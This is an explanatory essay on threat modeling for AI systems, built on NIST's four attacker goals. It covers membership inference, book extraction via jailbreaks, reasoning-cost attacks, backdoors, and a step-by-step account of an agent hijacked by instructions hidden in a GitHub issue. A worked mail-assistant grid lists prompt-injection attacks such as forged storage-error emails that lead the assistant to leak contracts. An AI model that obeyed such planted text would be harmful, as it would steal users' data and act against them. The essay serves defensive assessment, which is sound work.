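Attackers can use the same method from the same position for opposite purposes. Vassilev and colleagues describe two attempts to poison a spam filter with email. In one, researchers trained a filter on spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail, so that it began to block legitimate messages. In the other, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail around 2016, hoping to teach its filter to let their later malicious mail through. The researchers made their filter useless, while the attackers needed Gmail's to keep working but miss their messages. A defender who watches for a rise in blocked mail would catch only the researchers' attack.

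### The four goals

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals:

- In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system.
- In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system fail at its intended task and produce output that serves the attacker.
- In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted or proprietary information, such as training data, model weights or documents that a language model can retrieve.
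- In misuse enablement, the attacker gets around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output.

| Goal | Attack on a predictive system | Attack on a language-model system |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Poisoning a spam filter until it blocks legitimate mail | Planting text that makes the model do a long task before it answers |
| Integrity violation | Putting stickers on a road sign so that a vision system misreads it | Planting text that makes the model summarise a document wrongly |
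| Privacy compromise | Working out whether a patient's record was in a classifier's training data | Getting the model to reproduce text from its training data |
| Misuse enablement | None | Jailbreaking the model to get instructions that its developer restricted |

Misuse applies only to generative AI because a classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, and its owner rarely has a reason to forbid any of them. A language model can write almost anything, so its developer trains it to refuse some requests, and attackers try to get around those refusals. People can still use predictive AI for bad ends, such as tracking a dissident with face recognition, but they use the system as its developer built it.

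Misuse also differs from an integrity violation because the user gets the output they asked for, against the developer's wishes. A user who makes a plainly malicious request and gets an answer hasn't strictly circumvented anything, but the harm is the same, so a vendor should count such answers as misuse.

NIST uses "privacy" where security engineers usually say "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in this field use "privacy" for leaks of secrets about the model, such as its weights, and for leaks of personal or other sensitive data through the model's output. "Confidentiality" could also mislead, because a hospital can use cryptography to keep patient records confidential throughout training, and an attacker may still learn about those records by querying the finished model. Oddly, under NIST's usage, stealing a company's weights counts as a privacy compromise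 even if it exposes nobody's personal data.

### Goals and methods

The index to the NIST taxonomy lists prompt injection under all four attacker goals. An injected instruction can stall a system, falsify its answers, leak its data or make it produce restricted output. A vendor who claims to protect against prompt injection has therefore named an attack method without saying which of these outcomes they tested for.

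Bugcrowd's list of attacker goals mixes outcomes with ways of reaching them. It can be sorted as follows.

| Item on Bugcrowd's list | Outcome or means | NIST goal |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | Outcome | Integrity |
| Data exfiltration | Outcome | Privacy |
| Unauthorised tool action | Either | Integrity, plus any further loss the action causes |
| Plan hijacking | Usually a means | Integrity, plus any further loss |
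| Persistent backdoor | Means | Depends on what the trigger makes the model do |
| Exhausted compute or budget | Outcome | Availability |

The list omits misuse, although the same post describes a jailbreak. The last row does not quite fit the definition of availability, because an attacker can run up a large bill without slowing the service for anyone. Vassilev and colleagues still put attacks that increase computation under availability, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun group denial of service with what they call "Denial of Cash".

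Dehghantanha and Homayoun list seven goals for attacks on agents and divide them into enablers and outcomes. Privilege escalation, persistence and supply-chain compromise are enablers, which give the attacker more leverage, while data theft, resource abuse and fraud are outcomes, which do the damage. The seventh goal, subverting the agent's integrity, is an outcome if the attacker stops there and an enabler if the attacker uses it to pursue another goal.

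### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

Barreno and colleagues' distinction between targeted and indiscriminate attacks applies within each goal and affects how an evaluator should count successes. Suppose a spam filter classifies 9,800 of 10,000 test messages correctly. An indiscriminate poisoning attack might reduce that to 7,800, and anyone monitoring the filter would see its accuracy fall from 98% to 78%. A targeted attack that gets five of one fraudster's messages through the filter would reduce accuracy only to 97.95%, even though the attacker succeeded with every message they cared about. An evaluator should measure an indiscriminate attack by the change in average performance and a targeted one by the share of chosen targets on which it works.

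"Targeted" has a different meaning for evasion attacks, which alter an input to a finished model. A targeted attacker wants a particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attacker accepts any. If an attack makes a classifier mislabel 90 of 100 images but gives only 30 of them the label the attacker wanted, its untargeted success rate is 90% and its targeted success rate is 30%.

The distinction matters for privacy too. *Retracing the Past* (2025) studies untargeted extraction, in which the attacker tries to recover any training text. Such an attacker can keep whatever text is easiest to extract, so their success is weak evidence of whether someone could recover one named person's record.

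### Measuring integrity and misuse

Evaluators measure a classifier's integrity by comparing its accuracy with and without the attack. For an agent, they count the runs in which it carried out the attacker's action. They should also count the runs in which it completed the user's task, because an agent that does nothing gets a perfect security score.

Misuse has no such objective check. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT supply harmful requests, and a person or another model judges the responses. The judge has to distinguish real help from answers that agree to help but contain nothing useful. When harmful responses are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as with detectors for rare backdoors. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The reported rate would be 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%, nearly six times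 the true rate. A vendor who reports a misuse rate should say who or what judged the responses and how often people agreed with the verdicts.

### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker learns nothing else. For example, if the model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

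Researchers define success through a game. A challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the training data or a new one from the same source. The attacker can query the model and has to say whether the record was in the training data. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that the record is a member of the training data if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold, since training reduces the loss on training examples. In more elaborate attacks, the attacker trains shadow models to imitate the target, using data whose membership the attacker knows, and learns from them how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members.

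A common measure of success is the membership advantage:

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. An attacker who guesses at random flags both groups equally often and has an advantage of zero. The table compares two hypothetical attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

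| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 600 | 100 |
| Non-members flagged | 400 | 1 |
| True-positive rate | 60% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.1% |
| Advantage | 0.20 | 0.099 |
| Flagged records that are members | 60% | 99% |

Attack A has twice the advantage, but Attack B is far more dangerous to the 100 people it identifies, because the attacker can be almost certain that each is a member. The gap widens when non-members are more common, as they usually are. With 1,000 members among 100,000 people, only 1.5% of the people Attack A flags would be members, compared with about 50% for Attack B.

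Evaluators should therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, alongside any average. The area under the ROC curve, a popular summary of the trade-off between the two rates at every threshold, can also mislead, because an attack can score poorly on it and still identify a few people with near certainty.

Differential privacy can limit the attacker's success in advance. It is a property of a training method that adds carefully chosen noise, and its strength depends on a parameter ε. In its basic form, it guarantees that

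true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of members. But the noise makes models less accurate, so developers often choose a much larger ε. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, according to Vassilev and colleagues. At that value e^ε is more than 300 million, so the inequality no longer puts a useful limit on attacks. Vassilev and colleagues recommend supplementing the theory with audits, in which the developer plants artificial records in the training data and checks whether an attack can detect them. If a vendor says it uses differential privacy, buyers should ask for the value of ε.

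### Extracting training data

Training-data extraction goes further than membership inference, because the attacker recovers the text itself. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025, with black-box access and no token probabilities. They first checked whether a model would continue a short passage from the start of a book and, if it did, kept asking for more. They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that appeared in the output in long, almost unaltered passages.

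The table shows one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues tried several settings for each model and chose those that recovered the most text. They do not claim that the figures are the maximum for any model or that they rank the models by risk. Harry Potter was also an unusually good target. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, chosen mostly because an open-weight model had memorised them heavily, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. All four models are now old, although the method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025.

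A famous novel is hardly private, and the immediate dispute over these results concerns copyright. The results show that refusal training and filters did not reliably keep memorised text out of the output, but they are weaker evidence about personal records. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports earlier findings that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a text is repeated in training, and the amount of context the attacker supplies. Popular novels are probably repeated many times on the web, while a customer's complaint may appear only once. The risk is higher if a vendor fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a small set of support tickets.

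Extraction claims can also be false positives. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a model may produce a passage word for word without having seen it in training, because some text is easy to predict. In the usual test, researchers supply 50 tokens and check whether the model produces the next 50. If the passage is a standard legal notice, a match may show only that legal notices resemble one another. To avoid this error, researchers can run the same test on similar text that was not in the training data, and claim extraction only when the model assigns the passage a much higher probability than it assigns that text. False positives are much less of a concern for Ahmed and colleagues' best results, since a model could not plausibly produce most of a novel without having seen it.

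### Running up the cost

Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, have given availability attackers a new target. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_rp + L_out)

where κ is the cost per token and the three lengths are those of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The attacker controls the prompt directly, but the model determines the length of the reasoning, so a short, cheap prompt can cause a very expensive response.

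Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write such prompts and tested them on seven open models and three commercial ones, from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families. Responses averaged 18,759 tokens, 6 to 7 times as many as for ordinary queries. A vendor needs that ratio to work out the extra cost of an attack. The attacker's leverage is the ratio of response length to prompt length, which averaged 286.7. The prompts read like normal questions, and 98.4% of them got past a strict combination of input and output detectors.

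In Liu and colleagues' simulation, malicious requests made up 10% of traffic but took 64.3% of computing time and roughly halved the number of legitimate requests served. That share implies that each malicious request took about 16 times as long as a normal one. At 6 to 7 times as long, malicious requests would have taken only 40% to 44% of computing time. Long responses also take more time per token, which may explain part of the difference. The simulation allowed responses of up to about 32,000 tokens, so the attack should do less damage to a service with a lower limit.

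Attackers in the other two positions can also increase the work a model does. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes OverThink, in which an attacker plants decoy puzzles in public content that a reasoning model will read. The added work reached 46 times the normal amount when the planted text was generic, and 7.8 times when the attacker fitted it to its surroundings. The survey also covers a supply-chain attack in which poisoning less than 1% of the training data made a model produce endless output after a trigger.

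OverThink's victims still received correct answers, so an evaluator who measured only accuracy would have missed the attack. Evaluators have to record tokens, time or money to measure availability. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026) reports both average and maximum token counts, which is sensible because a few extreme requests may barely change the average.

Who pays depends on the contract. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee absorbs the cost, while a vendor that pays a model host by the token receives the bill for its users' attacks. Either can cap the length of each response and the total use per account. The length cap works whether or not anyone recognises the attack, but it will also cut off some answers to legitimate questions that need long reasoning.

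### When one violation causes another

Attacks on agents often violate more than one property. Bugcrowd describes a February 2025 incident involving ChatGPT Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. It can be broken into steps:

1. An attacker hid instructions in an issue on GitHub, and Operator read them while working for a user.
2. Operator abandoned the user's task and retrieved the user's private email address from a site where the user was logged in. This was an integrity violation, but the address had not yet reached anyone who shouldn't have it.
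3. Operator entered the address into a form that the attacker controlled. This was another action that the user had not requested.
4. The form submitted its contents automatically, which avoided the dialogs that would have asked the user to confirm. The attacker now had the address, and the integrity violation had become a privacy compromise.

Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack a blend of integrity and privacy attacks. The most useful rule for a threat model is to list the violations in order, with the final loss as the attacker's goal and the earlier ones as steps towards it. Under this rule, the Operator attack is "integrity → privacy". The extraction of books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 is "misuse → privacy", because Ahmed and colleagues had to jailbreak both models first. Each attack appears once in a count of attacks by goal, under privacy.

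Evaluators should measure the steps of an attack separately. Suppose an agent makes the unwanted tool call in 20 of 100 test runs, and a filter on outgoing data stops 15 of the resulting leaks. A vendor who reports only that data leaked in 5% of runs hides that attackers can control the agent in 20% of them. If the agent had a payment tool, the same weakness could lead to a fraudulent payment, which the filter would not stop. Reporting only the 20% would leave the buyer unable to tell whether the filter works.

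If investigators cannot tell after an incident what the attacker ultimately wanted, they should record the last violation that the evidence supports and mark the goal as uncertain. For example, an agent's unexpected tool call may have been part of a failed theft or a test of whether a larger attack would work.

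## Combining the axes in one grid

Three levels of knowledge, three positions and four goals give a grid of 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 cells, each describing one kind of attacker. The cell "grey-box, indirect, privacy", for example, describes an outsider who knows part of how a system works and plants text to make it leak data. If a vendor claims that its system withstands this attacker, a tester can try to prove the claim wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a security claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

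Few vendors could afford to run 36 sets of tests. They don't have to, because evidence about one attacker often covers weaker ones too.

### When one attacker is at least as strong as another

Attacker A is at least as strong as attacker B if both have the same position and goal, and A can do everything that B can. "Everything" includes what the attacker can observe and how often they can try, as well as what they know. Let S(A) be the set of strategies open to A, and let P(s) be the probability that strategy s reaches the goal. Since S(A) contains every strategy in S(B),

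max{P(s) : s in S(A)} ≥ max{P(s) : s in S(B)}

Two things follow:

- A defence that holds against A also holds against B. If no strategy in the larger set succeeds more than 1% of the time, none in the smaller set does.
- An attack that works for B is also available to A, who can simply ignore any extra knowledge.

A vendor can skip tests against weaker attackers once a defence has held against a stronger one, and a buyer can reject a claim that a defence resists a strong attacker as soon as a weaker one defeats it.

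Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, apply similar reasoning to the parts of an AI system. They list which abilities imply others. For example, an attacker who can change a whole dataset can also read it and change part of it. For each attack, they record only the weakest ability that makes it possible. This is a good habit for assessors too, because more people can carry out an attack that needs little knowledge.

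The ordering applies to the attacker's best strategy, but a test measures only the strategies the tester tried, so test results may not follow it. In Hofer and colleagues' comparison, for example, a vendor who had run only the white-box method would have underestimated both attackers.

Knowledge labels also rank attackers only when everything else is equal. A white-box attacker who can send one email is not necessarily stronger than a black-box customer who can make a thousand attempts. Two grey-box attackers may also be impossible to rank if one knows the base model and the other knows the system prompt. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) divides attacker knowledge into several dimensions and uses them to examine published defences. For instance, RONI, a poisoning defence, assumes that the attacker cannot see the training set, but its evaluation left out attackers who know a lot about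 other parts of the system.

The three attacker positions have no general order of strength. A direct attacker reads the response but can't put text into a colleague's session. An indirect attacker can, but usually sees no response. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use "contribute" for the ability to add data to something without being able to read it, which is what an indirect attacker can do to a context window. A supply-chain attacker may reach every customer at once, but generally has to act before a release or wait for the next update. A good test result for one position therefore can't replace a test of another.

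Attackers of a particular product may still be ordered by what they can do. In the GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested, a hostile project owner could do everything an outsider could, so a defence of the vendor's servers that stopped the owner would also have stopped the outsider.

### From 36 cells to 12

For each position, the assessor considers only the most knowledgeable plausible attacker. A defence that holds against this attacker also holds against anyone in the same position with the same access and less knowledge, so one knowledge level per position is enough. That leaves 3 × 4 = 12 cells.

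Deciding what is plausible takes judgment. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) points out that every system can withstand an attacker who does and observes nothing, but none can withstand an omnipotent one. A threat model therefore has to assume an attacker between these extremes. For a product that anyone can try, assuming that the attacker has only black-box knowledge is usually too optimistic. Eykholt and colleagues had the GitHub assistant's code and infrastructure diagram, but report that these only sped up their work. They think a determined attacker could have inferred similar information by using the assistant.

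The 24 discarded cells become useful again if a defence fails. When an attacker with full knowledge beats a filter, the buyer still wants to know whether one with less knowledge could too, and whether keeping the design secret helps, which it did only slightly for MELON.

The assessor then strikes out any cells that the product's design rules out. An assistant that receives only what its user types has no indirect attackers, which removes four cells. The reason for striking a cell has to be a fact about the product, such as a missing tool. A claim that a filter blocks the attack still needs testing, so that cell stays. The assessor should write the reason in each struck cell, because the next product update may make it false.

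A cell should not stay blank just because nobody thought of an attack. Chu plotted research papers on a different grid, with seven layers of an agent's architecture and four timescales. Seven of its 28 cells had no published defence, yet three of those seven contained documented attacks. A plain list of attacks would not have revealed these gaps. The exact counts are uncertain because Chu assigned the papers to cells without a second reader and companies may have unpublished defences.

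### A mail assistant

Suppose a company wants to buy an assistant for its employees' mail. The product runs on a closed model that another company hosts. It can read the company's mail and shared documents, and it can send mail. A typical request goes through these steps:

1. An employee asks what the company's suppliers wanted this week.
2. The vendor's software adds its system prompt and a list of tools, and sends everything to the model host.
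3. The model's output calls for a search. The software searches the mailbox and the shared documents, and adds the results to the context.
4. The model produces an answer or another tool call, such as a message to send. The software passes any message to the company's mail server, which sends it under the employee's name.
5. The software shows the answer to the employee and keeps a log.

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, write the context in which such an agent chooses its action at step t as

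C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩

P_sys is the system prompt, I_u the user's instruction, M_t the mail content available at that step, and Ω the set of tools. Each position controls different parts of this context. The employee writes I_u. Anyone who can email the company can write part of M_t, and in this product so can anyone who can edit a shared document. The vendor and its suppliers provide P_sys and Ω, along with the model and the software that connects everything.

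The assessor now chooses a knowledge level for each position. The direct attacker is an employee who may extract the system prompt and learn how the filters react but can't get the closed model's weights, so they are grey-box. The indirect attacker is an outsider who is also grey-box, because they can buy the same product and test attacks on it. The supply-chain attacker could work for the model host and have access to the weights, so the assessor should assume white-box knowledge.

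The table gives one attack for each cell. Likelihood is high if the attacker needs only what any stranger could get and similar attacks have worked on similar products. It is medium if they also need an account or a particular weakness, and low if they have little to gain or would have to compromise a well-protected supplier. Damage is low for a nuisance, medium for lost work or a temporary outage, and high if the company could lose money, confidential data or its customers' trust.

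| Position | Goal | Attack | Likelihood | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (grey-box) | Availability | An employee sends requests that cause very long reasoning and use up the company's monthly allowance | Low | Medium |
| Direct (grey-box) | Integrity | An employee gets the assistant to send a message in a manager's name | Medium | High |
| Direct (grey-box) | Privacy | An employee gets the assistant to quote a salary file that they have no right to open | Medium | High |
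| Direct (grey-box) | Misuse | An employee jailbreaks the model to write a scam | Medium | Low |
| Indirect (grey-box) | Availability | Text in an email stops the assistant from using its search tool | Low | Low |
| Indirect (grey-box) | Integrity | Text in an email makes the assistant report a false bank account for a supplier | High | High |
| Indirect (grey-box) | Privacy | Text in an email makes the assistant find a contract and send it to the attacker | High | High |
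| Indirect (grey-box) | Misuse | Text in an email makes the assistant write phishing messages and send them to the employee's contacts | High | High |
| Supply chain (white-box) | Availability | Altered weights make the model produce gibberish whenever the company's name appears | Low | Medium |
| Supply chain (white-box) | Integrity | A backdoor makes the model recommend one supplier whenever its name appears | Low | High |
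| Supply chain (white-box) | Privacy | An altered software package copies all the mail that the assistant retrieves | Medium | High |
| Supply chain (white-box) | Misuse | Poisoned training data creates a phrase that works as a jailbreak for anyone who types it | Low | Low |

The ratings are from the buyer's point of view. An employee who wants to write a scam can use another chatbot, so this product adds little to the company's own risk, though a victim of the scam would rate it differently. The likelihoods of the direct integrity and privacy attacks depend on whether tool calls run with the employee's own permissions. If the mail server and the document store enforce those permissions, both likelihoods fall to low.

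Experiments support the high ratings in the indirect row. Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows only the victim's email address. Ordinary hidden instructions succeeded in only 4.58% to 8.13% of their trials, which they attribute to conflict with the user's request. Their own attack imitates technical messages about the mailbox, such as a storage error, so that the action the attacker wants looks like a repair. It succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials (73.54%). They also hijacked all 63 real applications they tested, in fewer than two attempts on average. A prototype blocked the attack by checking the supposed error against the mailbox's actual state, which the existing applications did not do.

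Wu and colleagues group the possible harms as theft of private mail, phishing from the victim's account, deceptive answers and pollution of the mail service. These fit the four goals fairly well. Phishing belongs under misuse here because the attacker wants output that the developer has restricted. Vassilev and colleagues discuss indirect attacks only under availability, integrity and privacy, but they write that there are "at least three" goals, so a fourth is possible.

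A public challenge produced a much lower success rate. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) simulated a mail assistant that could send mail and invited people to attack it. The 839 participants knew how the defences worked, but not the system prompt or the exact name of the mail tool. They couldn't see the model's output, but they learned which steps of an attack had succeeded. To win, an email had to reach the model's context, get past the defences and trigger the tool with the right recipient and content. At the hardest level, the content had to include a profit forecast from another email. Of 208,095 distinct texts, about 29,000 triggered the tool and about 3,000 (1.4%) also got past the defences.

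The 1.4% includes every failed idea from every participant, while Wu and colleagues' 73.54% is for a single attack that they had already developed. The challenge also added dedicated defences, which a real product may lack. It matters more for the grid that emails cost almost nothing and an outsider needs only one to work. But the choice of model also matters. Abdelnabi and colleagues used techniques from successful attacks to generate 500 new texts, of which 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. An attacker could still send 500 emails, but the company would have more chances to notice.

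The supply-chain ratings have less support, because neither the vendor nor the buyer can inspect the hosted model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend that defenders state and justify their assumptions about such components, even when the supplier's system is completely closed. For example, the "low" rating for altered weights might depend on the assumption that no employee of the host can replace a model alone. If the host can't confirm this, the rating should go up.

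### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the vendor replaces the closed model with an open-weight one and runs it unaltered on its own servers. Anyone can download the same weights, so the direct and indirect attackers become white-box. All eight of their cells change because they can rehearse attacks on a private copy. Direct misuse matters even less, because an employee who wants restricted output can download the model and train away its refusals. The supply-chain attacker was already white-box, but whoever publishes or redistributes the weights replaces the model host as a supplier. The vendor can at least hash and scan the files.

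Now suppose the vendor keeps the closed model, but the company does not let the assistant send mail. Wu and colleagues note that an agent's permissions limit what an attacker can do with it, and several cells change:

- The assessor can strike the direct integrity cell, with the reason "no tool that acts on other people".
- Damage from indirect misuse falls to low, since the phishing text reaches only the employee who made the request.
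- Indirect integrity stays as it was, because the false bank account appears in the answer.
- Indirect privacy also stays, although a hurried assessor might strike it. EchoLeak showed that data can leave through a link without any outgoing mail, so the vendor would also have to stop its software from loading links that the model writes.

The company should withdraw the permission at the mail server, since planted text might override a ban in the system prompt. Even then, the altered package in the supply-chain row can still copy whatever the assistant reads.

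Customer fine-tuning has less obvious effects. Suppose again that the assistant can send mail, and that the vendor lets the company train its own version of the model on old mail. An employee who controls the training data can remove the model's refusals, so direct misuse becomes more likely. Direct privacy also gets worse, because the model may memorise messages and reproduce them for employees who couldn't open the originals. Permission checks on the search tool won't prevent this, because the text comes from the model's weights rather than a search.

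Fine-tuning also gives outsiders a position in the supply chain, because they can send malicious emails that the company then collects for training. Given Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results, a large archive of clean mail may offer little protection. The supply-chain cells for availability, integrity and misuse therefore go from low to medium likelihood. They stay in the white-box row, even though this outsider has never seen the weights, because an attacker who has seen them could use the same attack.

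### How an attack moves between cells

An attacker can use what they gain in one cell to start again from a stronger one. Vassilev and colleagues say that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because someone who has recovered the weights can then use white-box methods. An attacker who extracts a spam filter in order to evade it moves like this:

black-box, direct, privacy → white-box, direct, integrity

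With a large language model, attackers have so far recovered only part of the weights through queries, so the full move is more realistic for small classifiers. But the mail assistant allows a more modest version. An outsider buys an account, extracts the system prompt and the names of the tools, and uses them to write a better email to another company:

black-box, direct, privacy → grey-box, indirect, privacy

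A test that ignores the first step can badly understate the risk. Suppose an email works 5% of the time if the attacker doesn't know the system prompt and 40% of the time if they do, and that attempts to extract the prompt succeed 60% of the time. An attacker who tries extraction first has an overall success rate of

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%

A vendor who assumes the prompt stays secret would report 5%. The assessor should therefore lower the knowledge level for a position only if the attacker has no realistic way to learn more.

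Attackers can also use what they learn from one product to attack another. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted attacks from the mail challenge to a simplified coding agent, and 37% succeeded.

An attack on a coding agent can even turn an outsider into a supply-chain attacker against other companies:

indirect, integrity (against the coding agent) → supply chain, any goal (against users of the code)

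Eykholt and colleagues found that when an error report in an issue contradicted the project's code, the GitHub assistant often treated the report as correct. An outsider could forge a report, get the assistant to change its own copy of the code to match, and so corrupt the fix it proposed. If the project's owner accepts a fix with a hidden flaw, every product that uses the code may inherit the flaw. Eykholt and colleagues list this as a possible objective for the attacker, but they don't report a case in which a flaw reached another company's product.

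The mail assistant's vendor might itself use a coding agent of this kind. A stranger could then cause the altered package in the supply-chain row by posting an issue on one of the vendor's public projects. A buyer who tested only the mail assistant would probably miss this path. The likelihood in that cell depends partly on how carefully the vendor's developers review agent-written code.

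## Other frameworks, and what the three axes miss

The grid starts from the attacker. Other widely used frameworks start from the system's components, the attacker's steps, a list of common risks, the defences, or a single known flaw, so each can reveal things the grid leaves out. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that NIST's taxonomy, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the problem, and Zeltser, in *Making Sense of Security for AI*, says much the same of a similar set. Cisco and Zeltser both have their own frameworks to promote, but their criticism is reasonable and also applies to the three axes.

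| Framework | Starting point | What the analyst gets | Information about the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Each component, and six types of violation | A list of threats per component | Little |
| MITRE ATLAS | Steps that attackers or researchers have taken | A sequence of techniques | What the attacker does at each stage |
| OWASP lists | Risks that experts consider most serious | Ten ranked headings | Varies by heading |
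| AI Defense Matrix | Assets, and defensive functions | Gaps in the defences | None |
| CVSS | One known vulnerability | A severity score from 0 to 10 | Where the attack comes from and what privileges it needs |

### What each framework adds

STRIDE is the oldest of these frameworks. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The analyst checks whether each component of a system is open to spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, or elevation of privilege. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to tools. It lists 57 threats across five components and scores them for severity. Tool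 poisoning, in which a tool's description contains malicious instructions, scored 46.5 out of 50.

Going through the components makes it harder to forget one, such as the server that grants permissions. STRIDE also includes repudiation, which is missing from the four attacker goals. If the mail assistant sends a payment instruction, the company may later have to prove whether an employee, a stranger's email or an error by the model caused it. But STRIDE has no obvious category for misuse, because a user who jailbreaks a model does not have to impersonate anyone or gain access to anything new.

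Infosecurity Magazine objects that STRIDE was designed for deterministic software, whereas a generative model may give different outputs for the same input, so defenders can offer only statistical assurance. That is a good reason to attach a success rate to each threat, but analysts can still go through the system component by component.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a public knowledge base that breaks attacks into steps. Release 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are things the adversary is trying to do, such as reconnaissance, persistence and exfiltration. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* reports that 14 of them come from ATT&CK, MITRE's framework for attacks on ordinary computer networks, and counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May release. Criminals have not used every technique, and MITRE labels each one's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realised. *MITRE ATLAS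 Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter for sorting techniques by maturity.

ATLAS combines knowledge and access in one tactic, AI Model Access, which ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where its data is collected. An assessor has to separate the two to enter an ATLAS case in the grid. But ATLAS preserves the order of events, which a security team needs when deciding what to log.

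The AI Defense Matrix, by Zeltser and Sounil Yu, sets eight classes of asset against the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It leaves out the attacker. Each of the 48 cells holds a process or technology, and an empty cell may be a gap. For example, the mail assistant's retrieved messages and stored memory belong in the row for runtime data. If the vendor has a filter under "protect" but nothing under "recover", it can't find and delete the planted text after a successful attack, and the attacker grid would not show this gap.

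The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates one flaw at a time. Version 4.0, published in 2023, has fields for where an attack can come from, how complex it is, what privileges and user actions it requires, and what impact it has. An attack that needs no privileges usually comes from an outsider, but the fields don't distinguish a planted email from an altered package. CVSS also has no field for attacker knowledge, because scorers assume the attacker already knows the system's weaknesses, much as Kerckhoffs advised.

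Version 4.0 would have made the disagreement over EchoLeak's score easier to understand. Most of it came from the "scope" field, which version 4.0 replaces with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for other systems. Version 4.0 also distinguishes passive from active user interaction, and "passive" arguably describes an employee who only asks Copilot a routine question.

### Sorting the OWASP list

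OWASP, a community organisation for software security, publishes ranked lists of risks. OWASP (2026) describes its current list for language-model applications as the work of hundreds of experts, based on thousands of real incidents. However, the ranks do not measure how often each risk occurs. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, prompt injection kept first place despite low incident counts, which OWASP attributes to a "defense effect", presumably meaning that existing defences keep the count down.

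SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten entries. The table sorts them based on their names and usual meanings, and another assessor might place some differently.

| Entry | Position | Goal | Fits one position and goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Direct or indirect | Any | No, it is a method |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Any | Privacy | No, and it can happen without an attacker |
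| Excessive agency | Any | Any | No, it is a design flaw that increases the damage |
| Supply chain risks | Supply chain | Any | No, it is a position |
| Data and model poisoning | Mostly supply chain | Any | No, it is a method |
| Unbounded consumption | Any | Availability | No, and a heavy workload can cause it too |
| Misinformation | Any | Integrity | No, and the model may simply be wrong |
| Hidden context exposure | Usually direct | Privacy | Nearly |
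| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Direct or indirect | Usually integrity or privacy | No, it is a weak component |
| Improper output handling | Any | Any | No, it is a software flaw |

No entry in the OWASP Top 10 specifies what the attacker knows, so none strictly fits one of the 36 cells. Even without the knowledge axis, only hidden context exposure comes close to fitting. The list mixes attacks, flaws and outcomes, which is reasonable for a guide to what developers should worry about. But a vendor that says it "covers the OWASP Top 10" has not said which attackers it tested against.

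The OWASP list for agents also mixes steps in an attack with the losses that result. OWASP (2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of "agent goal hijack", but the hijack was a step in the attack, and the loss was the theft of data.

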